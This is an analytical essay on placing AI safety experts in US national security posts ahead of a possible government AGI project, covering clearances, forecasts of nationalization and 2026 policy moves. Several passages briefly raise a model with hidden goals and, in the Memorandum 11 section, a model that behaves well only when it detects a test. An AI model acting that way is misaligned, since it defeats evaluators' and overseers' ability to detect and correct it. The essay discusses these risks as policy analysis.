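# Placing AI Safety Experts in National Security Posts Before a Government AGI Project

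## What is the case for taking national security posts before a government AGI project exists?

Early placement is a career strategy in which AI safety experts take jobs with a security clearance in a defense department, an intelligence agency or a similar body before the government starts a large AI project of its own. Supporters of the strategy expect governments, above all the US government, to end up owning or directing the development of the most capable AI. They also expect such a project to be secret and officials to staff it with people they already trust. An expert who applies only when the project starts may therefore still be waiting to join while others decide how safely it will run.

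Proponents want national security posts to go to experts in alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing their behavior line by line. A system trained this way may pursue a high score, or some other goal that nobody chose, and still pass its tests.

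The stakes are highest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what might happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, defines it as AI that reaches human level in all cognitive areas. *Working in US AI policy* (2019), from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The two could arrive years apart, so people who agree that the state will step in "before AGI" may have different dates in mind. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 private companies build them, most prominently Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

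A government AGI project is a program in which a state owns, runs or directs the development of AGI, whether or not it formally takes over companies. It could be a crash program, a large and urgent state effort to build a technology in a few years, like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It could also be soft nationalization, in which the state controls AI companies through contracts, security rules, review and pressure without owning them. The difference matters for career planning because in a crash program the government's own staff might design the tests a model has to pass, while under soft nationalization company employees would keep designing them and officials would review their work.

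The US is the main case because the published argument is about it. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* points out that the federal government has jurisdiction over all three of those companies and over key parts of the chip supply chain.

### The agencies and their clearances

The posts are in the national security enterprise, which comprises the US defense department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The recipients of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential directive on AI in the enterprise, indicate its breadth. They include the secretaries of State, the Treasury, War, Energy and Homeland Security, the attorney general, and the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI. President Trump also sent it to the budget and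 personnel offices, which do no defense or intelligence work themselves but influence funding and hiring.

Some of these bodies contain others. For instance, the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, is part of the Department of War, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The Energy Department belongs in the enterprise because it looks after nuclear warheads. It also owns the national laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons, although contractors run most of the laboratories.

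Much of the work in these places requires a security clearance, an official finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Both federal employees and private contractors can hold one. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a clearance only establishes eligibility, and the holder also needs a job-related reason to see the material.

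Clearance levels correspond to the harm a leak could do. Confidential, the lowest, covers information that could damage national security in the wrong hands, according to *Understanding Security Clearance Levels* (2023) from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The standard is serious damage for Secret and grave damage for Top Secret, according to *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, USFCR's guide for would-be government contractors. DBL Lawyers' *Ultimate Guide to Security Clearance* (2025) estimates that roughly a fifth of all clearances are Top Secret. The Energy Department runs its own system, in which a Q clearance is broadly equivalent to Top Secret and also makes the holder eligible for data on nuclear weapons design.

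A compartment is a restricted body of classified information that even cleared people can see only if officials formally admit them to it. The best-known kind is Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers intelligence gathered from particular sources or by particular methods. DBL Lawyers stress that admission is an extra authorization, not a higher level of clearance.

A secret AGI project would very likely have one or more compartments of its own, which complicates the case for early placement. A Top Secret clearance obtained in 2026 would make someone easier to admit, but an official would still have to decide to admit them. The clearance also might not transfer smoothly between agencies. Agencies must accept each other's clearances, with some exceptions, but the Congressional Research Service finds it hard to determine how often they do.

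### The argument in five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The state will come to own or direct frontier AI development.
2. The project will draw on people who are already cleared and trusted.
3. Such people can change safety decisions.
4. They will still hold their original aims when it matters.
5. Taking the posts does not itself do more harm than good.

If all five are true, some people who understand alignment should be taking such posts now.

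One premise of the case is that governments will take control of AGI development. Supporters expect this mainly because AI that could design weapons, break into networks and speed up research would shift the balance of power between countries. They doubt that any government would leave such AI in private hands once its leaders understood this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. 80,000 Hours made a weaker forecast when it revised its article in 2023. It thought the US national security community was likely to "get involved" with advanced AI, but called the eventual extent of government involvement uncertain. A government can be involved as a customer or regulator without taking control, so one can accept the weaker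 forecast and still reject the premise.

People who already hold clearances could join a government AGI project perhaps a year sooner than outsiders. Clearances can take from months to more than a year, and most of the jobs require US citizenship. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government might bring in technical talent during an AI crisis, adds that even fast-track hiring routinely takes three to six months. Insiders can also earn the trust of the people in charge, which may well be the larger advantage because it could matter for as long as the project lasts. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (2025) advises people to build expertise and connections before a "policy window", a short period in which an event makes large changes possible. Its example is COVID-19, which almost overnight turned long-time biosecurity specialists into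 advisers on major decisions.

**Influence over safety.** An alignment specialist is better placed than a general or a cabinet secretary to judge many of the decisions a government project would face, such as how long to test a model before connecting it to other systems, what evidence to demand before the next round of training, and who has the authority to stop. Senior officials are generalists and often defer to experts, so 80,000 Hours thinks even fairly junior people can make a large difference. It also says that turning ideas into working rules is often harder than having them. If so, a good published list of safety measures would still need someone inside to carry it out.

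Supporters need not think that any given recruit will have this influence. In its older article, 80,000 Hours roughly estimated how many people US AI policy as a whole would need. It wanted at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, because it expected at least that many senior offices to take part in the decisions. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, about 200 people need to enter the field. The figures are guesses, but they illustrate a plan in which most entrants never take part in the decisions.

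**Keeping one's aims.** Value drift here means a gradual change in the aims a person acts on after joining an institution. Someone who joins a defense agency to make AI safe will spend years among colleagues whose job is to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. In a 2026 career review of AI safety work in national security, 80,000 Hours warns that recruits may have no colleague whose main motive is AI safety, and that they must be comfortable "serving US interests specifically". A supporter of early placement can reply that some change of mind is just learning, and that a person who understands why officials worry about rivals will argue with them better. But early placement is meant to put people inside who will press for caution when it requires sacrifices, so it fails if they stop doing so, even for good reasons.

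**Net harm.** 80,000 Hours comes closest to making the general case for getting people inside government early, but it is wary of the places where they would work. The same review lists a "real risk of doing harm" among the drawbacks, including by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours worries that having people in government may signal that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. It also says it has not recommended many defense department roles because they could do harm.

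Another harm, specific to this plan, is that people who recruit for a government AGI project before one exists, and speak of it as certain, may make the project seem natural and help bring it about. This could contribute to securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures, such as secrecy and military control, seem justified.

### One researcher's choice

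An invented case shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Joan, an American alignment researcher, has two job offers in the autumn of 2026. A frontier AI company wants her to look for hidden goals in its models before release. A defense agency wants her to test AI systems for national security use. The agency job is much like one at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, advertised that August at $121,785 to $158,322 a year on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site for people who want to do as much good as they can. Joan expects a government AGI project to begin in about 2029, and she takes the agency job so that she will already be in government, with a clearance, when it does.

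If the government never starts an AGI project and companies build AGI themselves, Joan would spend 2029 checking software that sorts satellite images, while the people she would have worked with at a company decide how to test the AGI.

Even if the project does come, officials might staff it by clearing several hundred company engineers on an emergency basis. Joan's early start would then give her no advantage, because the friend who took the company job would join the same week she did, with three more years of frontier experience and a boss who already relies on him.

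Joan may get in first and still make no difference, because the decision to continue training is made in a classified compartment she has no access to, or by a general with a deadline to meet. Or the general may listen to her, but after three years of briefings on Chinese AI she has come to see delay as the greater danger, and she tells him to continue. She might be right. But someone without her background would have told him the same thing, and the reason for having her there was that she would give different advice.

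The plan could also backfire if the first four premises hold. Joan could get inside government, keep her aims, and win some of her arguments, but officials could then cite her team's approval as proof that the system is safe and deploy it a year earlier than they would have dared to without her. In that case, it would have been better for her to stay away.

A chain of steps like this is less likely to hold than any single step. Suppose Joan gives a 70% chance to a state project, 70% to it favoring cleared people if it happens, 70% to her having real influence if she gets in, and 70% to her still having the same aims by then. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a low chance of success doesn't rule out the career. 80,000 Hours accepted that the median person in AI policy would have little social impact, but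 still recommended the career because the rare successes could be very large.

Harm enters the sum differently, since Joan may do some of it whether or not a project ever starts. Leaving aside whatever the post is worth without a project, she should prefer the agency if

p × B − H > C

where p is the chance that the first four premises all hold, B is the good she would then do beyond what the next-best candidate would have done in her chair, H is the harm she expects to cause, and C is the good she expects to do at the company. A supporter of early placement can therefore live with a low p if B is big enough. It is harder to live with not knowing H.

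### Joining later, or advising from outside

Two other plans have the same goal. In one, Joan takes the company job, becomes as good as she can at alignment, and joins the government project once it starts. 80,000 Hours leaned this way in 2023. It generally preferred an AI policy role at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington, because the companies then had more influence on how AI developed, had fewer senior people sharing that influence, and taught their staff more about AI. It also thought that moving from a company into government would be relatively easy, and that the US government becoming more active would be a reason to move.

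That last judgment seems to conflict with the premise that a project will favor people who already have security clearances. The conflict is only partial, because 80,000 Hours was writing about policy jobs in general, and a secret project would be harder to enter than most. But anyone who could easily join later has little reason to take a post now.

Another advantage of waiting is that a late joiner can see where the project is before applying, though they arrive after its first rules are in place. According to the same article, to be present when the decisions are made, you must either be lucky or guess which part of government will win the disputes over who is in charge, and "position yourself well in advance". Joan has to make that guess in 2026. If she picks the Defense Department and the project goes to the Energy Department, she will have a security clearance but no role in the project.

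The other plan is to advise officials from outside government, while working for a research group, think tank or company. An adviser can usually publish, criticize and speak to several agencies at once, but knows only what officials choose to share, which may be very little once a project is secret. This plan also overlaps with early placement, because at least some outside advisers must first have been insiders. When Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, advertised for a *US/National Security Specialist* to build relationships with government officials and explain its technical work to decision-makers, it asked for at least three years in US intelligence or defense and a prior security clearance.

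The plans also differ in how much they depend on a government project. Joining late makes sense only if the government starts one, though Joan would have done useful work at the company in the meantime. Advising from outside doesn't require a project, because an adviser whom no official needs can still take the same findings to the companies.

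## Who predicted a government AGI project, and what did they say about its staff?

In 2024 and 2025, the people who predicted a government AGI project mostly expected its researchers to come from AI companies and officials to vet them once the project began. They wrote much less about who would fill the government's own posts. The case for early placement assumes that the state will take control and that the project will draw on people who are already cleared and trusted. The forecasts support the first premise but give mixed support at best to the second.

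### The forms of control they expected

Leopold Aschenbrenner based his forecast partly on COVID-19. He recalled in *Situational Awareness* that in late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected officials to ignore AI in the same way until something frightened them, and then to act all at once. The trigger might be an AI that hacked critical systems or helped a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading companies. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber in about 2026 or 2027.

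Aschenbrenner thought the government would take charge instead of just regulating, because companies could not protect their models from a determined Chinese intelligence effort and officials would not leave a chief executive in command of something with so much military power. He also doubted that competing companies would slow down when they needed to. He imagined a team whose alignment tests have become ambiguous and who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen its model. He wasn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he trusted startups even less.

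His project would not necessarily make researchers military employees. He compared it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). The project would have the urgency and secrecy of a crash program, but private firms would still do much of the work.

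Five months later the idea reached Congress in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. They asked Congress to let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill a project's orders before others.

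The Commission left most of the project's design open. It offered no specific investment strategies, according to Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to the others, told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the rest to the executive branch. He noted that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. The proposal was therefore closer to a very large purchase than to a government laboratory.

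The most detailed plan was *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. It drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading AI companies. It examined how a national project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might succeed or fail. Harris and Harris expected the project to be a public-private partnership, probably under the Energy Department.

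Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run an AGI project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore wanted to limit officials to general supervision and close monitoring of security, the chain of command, and AI control (the methods that keep a system from acting against its operators). Investors would keep funding more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for work that investors had little reason to fund, including control research.

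Soft nationalization is the main rival forecast. Those who expect it point out that Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and that their AI teams are closely tied to the rest of their businesses. A forced merger would bring years of lawsuits and political resistance, and would remove the private competition that many American officials credit for the country's lead. The government could get most of what it wants with smaller steps, such as requiring companies to report large training runs, then requiring its approval for them, then taking seats on their boards. It would take outright ownership only as a last resort.

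Government control might begin without a formal decision. Two officials could visit each leading company and say that their bosses want to follow its progress toward AGI and that nobody wants to involve Congress. Companies would have good reason to cooperate, because existing laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to make refusal risky.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the United States should not launch a Manhattan Project for AI, because rivals would probably sabotage one country's attempt to gain a permanent advantage. Everyone who spoke to Harris and Harris about secrecy agreed that China would find out about such a project, since it would use too much electricity to hide. Rather than oppose the project, Harris and Harris wanted it to include, from the start, operations to delay China's progress.

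### Was China racing?

The Commission offered Congress very little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Its full 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend an American program. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but nothing in the report supports his claim.

The report does document China's ambition to lead the world in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set 2030 as the deadline for reaching that goal and for building an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. A country could meet both targets by selling many ordinary AI products, so they don't imply a plan to build a single system that would change the balance of power.

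Kuiken answered this kind of doubt when he told Axios that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This is a good argument for watching China closely, but it doesn't justify a crash program, because it would apply just as well if China had no interest in AGI. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

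Somewhat better evidence appeared in 2025. Harris and Harris cited a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they valued at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. They also cited reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had made some employees hand in their passports. They thought the investment could be the first decisive move in a national superintelligence strategy. It could also be large-scale industrial policy, as the 2017 plan would suggest.

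All this counts against the Commission's advice more than against the forecast. Governments can start a race because they misjudge a rival, so even weak evidence could lead to a project.

The Commission's technical mistakes are more relevant to staffing. Its report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as a closed model. Its top recommendation defines AGI first as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and then as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. These definitions are incompatible, so it is hard to tell when the program would have succeeded.

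A supporter of early placement could fairly cite these errors as evidence that officials need technical advice. But the errors don't show whether the adviser has to be a cleared employee, since the report was public and an AI researcher with no clearance could have caught them in an afternoon.

### AGI by 2027?

Aschenbrenner's date for the project depended on his view that AGI could arrive by 2027. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that 2027 was too soon, and worried that leaders who believed in that date could justify almost anything, including nationalizing AI companies.

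The main objection was that AI models matched patterns in their training data and could not reason about new situations. Kannegieter cited test results to support this. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning without language, the best model in July 2024 scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems when the numbers had five digits. Kannegieter also expected trouble from a shortage of good training data, which some analysts thought would run out around 2028, and from hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that nobody knew how to prevent. An AI doing research would soon become useless if it introduced a few false statements into each experiment and then built on them.

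Later results count against the article's doubts about reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the ARC puzzles in December 2024, less than five months after the article appeared. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems are new every year, so the models could not have memorized the answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. METR measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person.

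Kannegieter also doubted that AI would soon do AI research by itself, a claim that is harder to judge. Insiders at the leading companies told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was writing as much as half of their company's code, but writing code is only part of research. Aschenbrenner didn't expect AI to be rapidly improving itself until 2028 or 2029, so that claim can't be tested yet.

AI has advanced roughly as fast as he expected, but private companies still build the frontier models in December 2026. He gave the government until 2028, so his political forecast may still prove right. For now, anyone planning a career around his dates has much better evidence for his forecast about AI than for his political one.

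Supporters of early placement tend to share Aschenbrenner's short timelines, which also create a problem for the strategy. If the project starts by the end of 2028, a person who applies for a government job in December 2026 has about two years before it begins and may spend the first waiting for a clearance, which leaves little time to earn anyone's trust. The slower timeline Kannegieter favored would suit the strategy better, since a new recruit could be a senior official by the time the project began.

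### Who would do the work

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and form the core of the project. He was thinking of his former colleagues and their friends. He closed the chapter by addressing "those of us who get the call" and told them the secure site would feel a lot like San Francisco, with the same small circle of people discussing AI on weekends.

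He said less about the officials who would oversee them. He suggested requiring Senate confirmation for the most important ones, because Congress had known so little about the Manhattan Project. He also wanted the government to start a couple of years early to give key officials time to prepare. He didn't explain who would teach them about alignment, the gap that early placement is supposed to fill. On his account, the project would recruit Joan's friend at the AI company rather than Joan, who tests systems at her defense agency. She would be too junior for the posts that need Senate confirmation and too far from frontier research for the core team.

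When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an AGI program, it asked for contracts and priority access to supplies but did not address staffing. This is a little surprising, because in the same list of recommendations it wanted the Commerce Department to improve its staffing for export controls by hiring more in-house experts, setting up a fellowship to attract talent from other agencies, and working more closely with the national laboratories. When Axios asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that the risks would need to be confronted along the way. His answer suggests he had not thought about arranging for alignment specialists in advance.

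Harris and Harris wanted a government AGI project to have at least one full-time expert in AI control with deep technical knowledge, some authority over development and deployment across the whole project, and direct access to its leaders. A former senior intelligence executive had suggested the role to them, as a kind of ombudsman. They worried that signs of a dangerous system would be ambiguous, and that leaders in a race with China would be tempted to apply a superficial fix and carry on.

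Harris and Harris made several other recommendations that would give alignment specialists more influence. They wanted leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to separately approve major decisions, such as starting a training run likely to produce a weapon. They also wanted the project to reserve a significant share of its computing power and talent for control research, and to protect researchers who contradicted their managers. They recommended that government overseers talk constantly with technical staff. Many people on both sides had complained to them that companies' policy teams were filtering what officials heard.

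This is the strongest support in any of these plans for the idea that an alignment specialist inside the project could matter. But a single control expert with authority over the whole project would need a record that impressed both the field and the government. Obvious candidates in 2026 would include people who have run alignment teams at AI companies. Someone with Joan's career might instead join the overseers, where understanding both the research and how an agency works would be useful.

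Soft nationalization would create a different set of jobs. Company researchers would stay in their jobs, and the government would place its own people alongside them. It might station permanent liaisons inside each company, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, or appoint board members and advisers to company leaders. Liaisons would need enough technical knowledge to notice what a company hadn't told them. Officials would probably look first among people already in government, if only because they would want someone they could trust with classified information about China.

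Early placement may help most if government control begins with informal visits. An agency that just wanted to monitor a company would be unlikely to advertise the job. It would send an existing employee who seemed to know about AI, and it might have very few of them. The visits would also start well before any official project, so an insider could influence what the government first asked about, while an outsider might not know the visits were happening.

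### Clearances, or something faster

Nobody who expects a secret project thinks it could skip vetting. Harris and Harris wrote that vetting would have to cover researchers as well as the guards and technicians around them, because locking up the computers would not protect the researchers' ideas. Researchers at the leading companies believed that some individual ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. Aschenbrenner, who complained that AI companies did not vet their employees at all, expected the core team to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

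Those who predicted a project differed over whether vetting its staff should mean an ordinary security clearance. Security and intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the Top Secret clearance process was too slow and missed a lot of useful information, some of it freely available online. Harris and Harris wanted private firms to run faster and more thorough checks. Under their proposal, a presidential order would have to link admission to the project to those checks and allow companies to hire and dismiss people based on the results. Even contractors at the project's data centers would not necessarily need government clearances.

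Harris and Harris also wanted a way to give foreign researchers security clearance. A senior researcher at a leading company told them that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a large share were Chinese nationals. The Chinese government pressures researchers through their relatives and property in China, so Harris and Harris accepted that the project would have to turn some able people away, but they did not think it could manage with Americans alone. They proposed expanding Limited Access Authorization, which helps the national laboratories employ foreigners.

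Hendrycks and colleagues cited the same shortage as an argument against a Manhattan Project. They pointed out that many of the best AI researchers in the United States are Chinese nationals, and that many of the others would struggle to get a security clearance. A project that required clearances would therefore exclude much of the talent it needed.

How much Joan gains from an early clearance depends on which of these problems the government accepts. If it insisted on ordinary clearances, it would be short of qualified people, and an alignment researcher who already had a clearance would be valuable. If it preferred speed, it could adopt something like the private checks and admit Joan's friend within weeks. A government racing China would have a strong reason to change the rules for the researchers it most wanted, but less reason to change them for its own overseers, who would be fewer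 and easier to recruit from existing staff.

People who expect soft nationalization think the government might require key company researchers to get security clearances while staying in their jobs. A safety researcher could then get a clearance without applying for a government post. The government could also restrict these researchers' travel and stop them from later working for organizations tied to rival countries. In an extreme case, it might assign them to projects itself, which would amount to conscription.

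### Who tells safety experts to go in first

Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone was working out how to organize a government AGI project, and he urged people who study research institutions to start. They could do that work from a university, and he did not advise anyone to take a government job before the project began.

Harris and Harris came closer to recommending that experts be placed early. They expected the government to realize suddenly that it needed a project, and argued that it should prepare beforehand because much of the preparation takes years, including building secure data centers, setting up supply chains free of Chinese components and writing rules to stop a few people from seizing control of the technology. They did not apply this reasoning to staff, although it easily applies there too, since learning both alignment research and how a security agency works also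 takes years. To improve the government's knowledge in the meantime, they wanted officials to speak directly to researchers who still worked at the companies.

Hendrycks and colleagues opposed the kind of project that early placement prepares for, so they had no reason to recruit for it. The main recommendation in the case for soft nationalization is more research on which powers the government might use and how safety measures could fit them.

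The advice to get in early comes from sources other than the forecasters, mainly 80,000 Hours. It concerns AI policy in general, and most of it would still apply if private companies kept control of AGI. The full argument for early placement therefore mostly has to be pieced together from the forecasters' predictions of a government project and the career advisers' advice about timing.

The case for placing safety experts in national security posts in advance assumes that a project would favor people who already had clearances. But Aschenbrenner expected researchers to be vetted as they arrived, and Harris and Harris wanted to replace the clearance process because it was too slow. The assumption is more plausible for liaisons and overseers, whom the government would choose from people it knew, than for the researchers who would build the system.

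## How far has the US government taken direction of frontier AI by the end of 2026?

By December 2026 the US government had considerable influence over when AI companies released their most capable models and who could use them first. But it owned none of the leading companies, and there was no public sign that it was training a frontier model itself or choosing what the companies trained. The first premise of early placement is that the state will come to own or direct frontier AI. The events of 2026 make this more plausible than when Aschenbrenner published his forecast, but they fall well short of the project he described.

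The weakest form of state control over AI is voluntary review, in which companies can let officials examine their models and lose nothing if they decline. Soft nationalization covers a broad middle range, from pressure that a company can barely resist to a government veto over the company's training runs. The strongest form is a state-run project, in which officials decide what to train and when to stop.

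### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Department of War fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic objected to its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company change its terms of service. The 1950 law lets the president, among other things, require companies to fill government orders first, and it is the basis for the DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI supplies.

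In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard found it unclear how the Act could have applied. A law that puts the government's orders ahead of other customers' is an awkward fit when a company is willing to sell but wants to limit what the buyer does with the product.

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers through which a foreign adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. By August the administration was litigating the designation in federal court, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

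Pushing a company out of defense work is almost the opposite of nationalizing it, but it does put pressure on other AI companies. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of that action. The dispute was about the use of a finished model, so winning it would have given officials no say over how Anthropic trained or tested the next one.

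### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such advanced hacking abilities that senior officials met the company to discuss how to respond. According to Horizon Launchpad, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles attended with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the policy drafting. It has only a few dozen staff, and some of those who focused on AI were leaving around then. A small group of people already in government shaped national policy in about two months, which is encouraging for early placement.

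On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark to measure a model's advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

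All of this is optional for companies. Under section 3(c) of the order, section 3 cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but this does not limit any powers officials have under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the problems. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* emphasized that the order would leave behind a benchmark. A government could use it to measure when a model had become dangerous, which it would need to do before introducing mandatory licensing.

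But the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model with hidden goals and mediocre hacking skills would fall below the threshold, so the order gives nobody a reason to look for those goals. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Joan could have joined the team that built the benchmark and spent the summer without working on alignment.

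### Memorandum 11

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the government's own use of AI in defense and intelligence. He wanted agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, and gave them 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that staff could get these models from several vendors. The White House described this as "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

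The memorandum also addresses the kind of dispute the department had just had with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that the military or intelligence agencies depend on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year at a time.

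Suppose Anthropic discovers that a model it sold to the military six months ago behaves well only when it detects a test. The company could not withdraw the military's copy, and it would need an official's approval to retrain that copy materially. Someone in government would have to understand the problem well enough to approve the fix, perhaps while commanders were relying on the system. Of everything the government did in 2026, these restrictions are probably the best argument for having alignment specialists in government, and the argument applies even without a government AGI project.

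Trump also ordered agencies to prioritize research on what the White House calls steerability, which is close to alignment: the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. A specialist who wanted to do this research at a defense agency could now cite a presidential directive, though funding still depends on Congress.

Two clauses could support a state-run project. One allows agencies to develop AI internally when security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. The other requires a computing plan that includes new high-security facilities able to run next-generation AI at scale and a range for testing AI in national security uses.

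The clause on internal development is an exception to a policy of adapting commercial and open-source models. It has no budget, and the memorandum never mentions AGI. The computing plan is more relevant, because secure data centers were among the preparations that Harris and Harris wanted the government to start early. But agencies would need such facilities just to run purchased models on classified data, so the plan is only weak evidence that anyone intends to train a frontier model in them.

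The memorandum also requires agencies to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. This work may include jointly testing models for weaknesses, securing data centers and helping to vet staff. In the same document, Trump started work on a reserve of outside AI experts and gave a role to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public text may understate what the government has planned.

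### The summer releases and the August framework

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but these required Anthropic to withdraw the models from public use. The government had never used the controls this way. Anthropic was releasing new Fable models to the public again by November.

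Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, its newest family of models. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and the officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names it had given them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI complied, but according to Stratfor it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On the same day, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release a new version, Mythos 5, to a few approved organizations. The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on about July 8.

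In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but they did not publish it. While it was still secret, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, an argument he made in full in August at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he is also a vice president. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which is roughly what a licensing agency does. Companies can formally refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*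 (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, before the framework existed.

The argument fits the events of June and July well, but it is harder to apply to the framework, which hardly anyone outside the government and the companies has read. It is also uncertain how much Anthropic's treatment was meant as a warning. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI agreed to the delay, so nobody learned what officials would have done if it had released GPT-5.6 to everyone.

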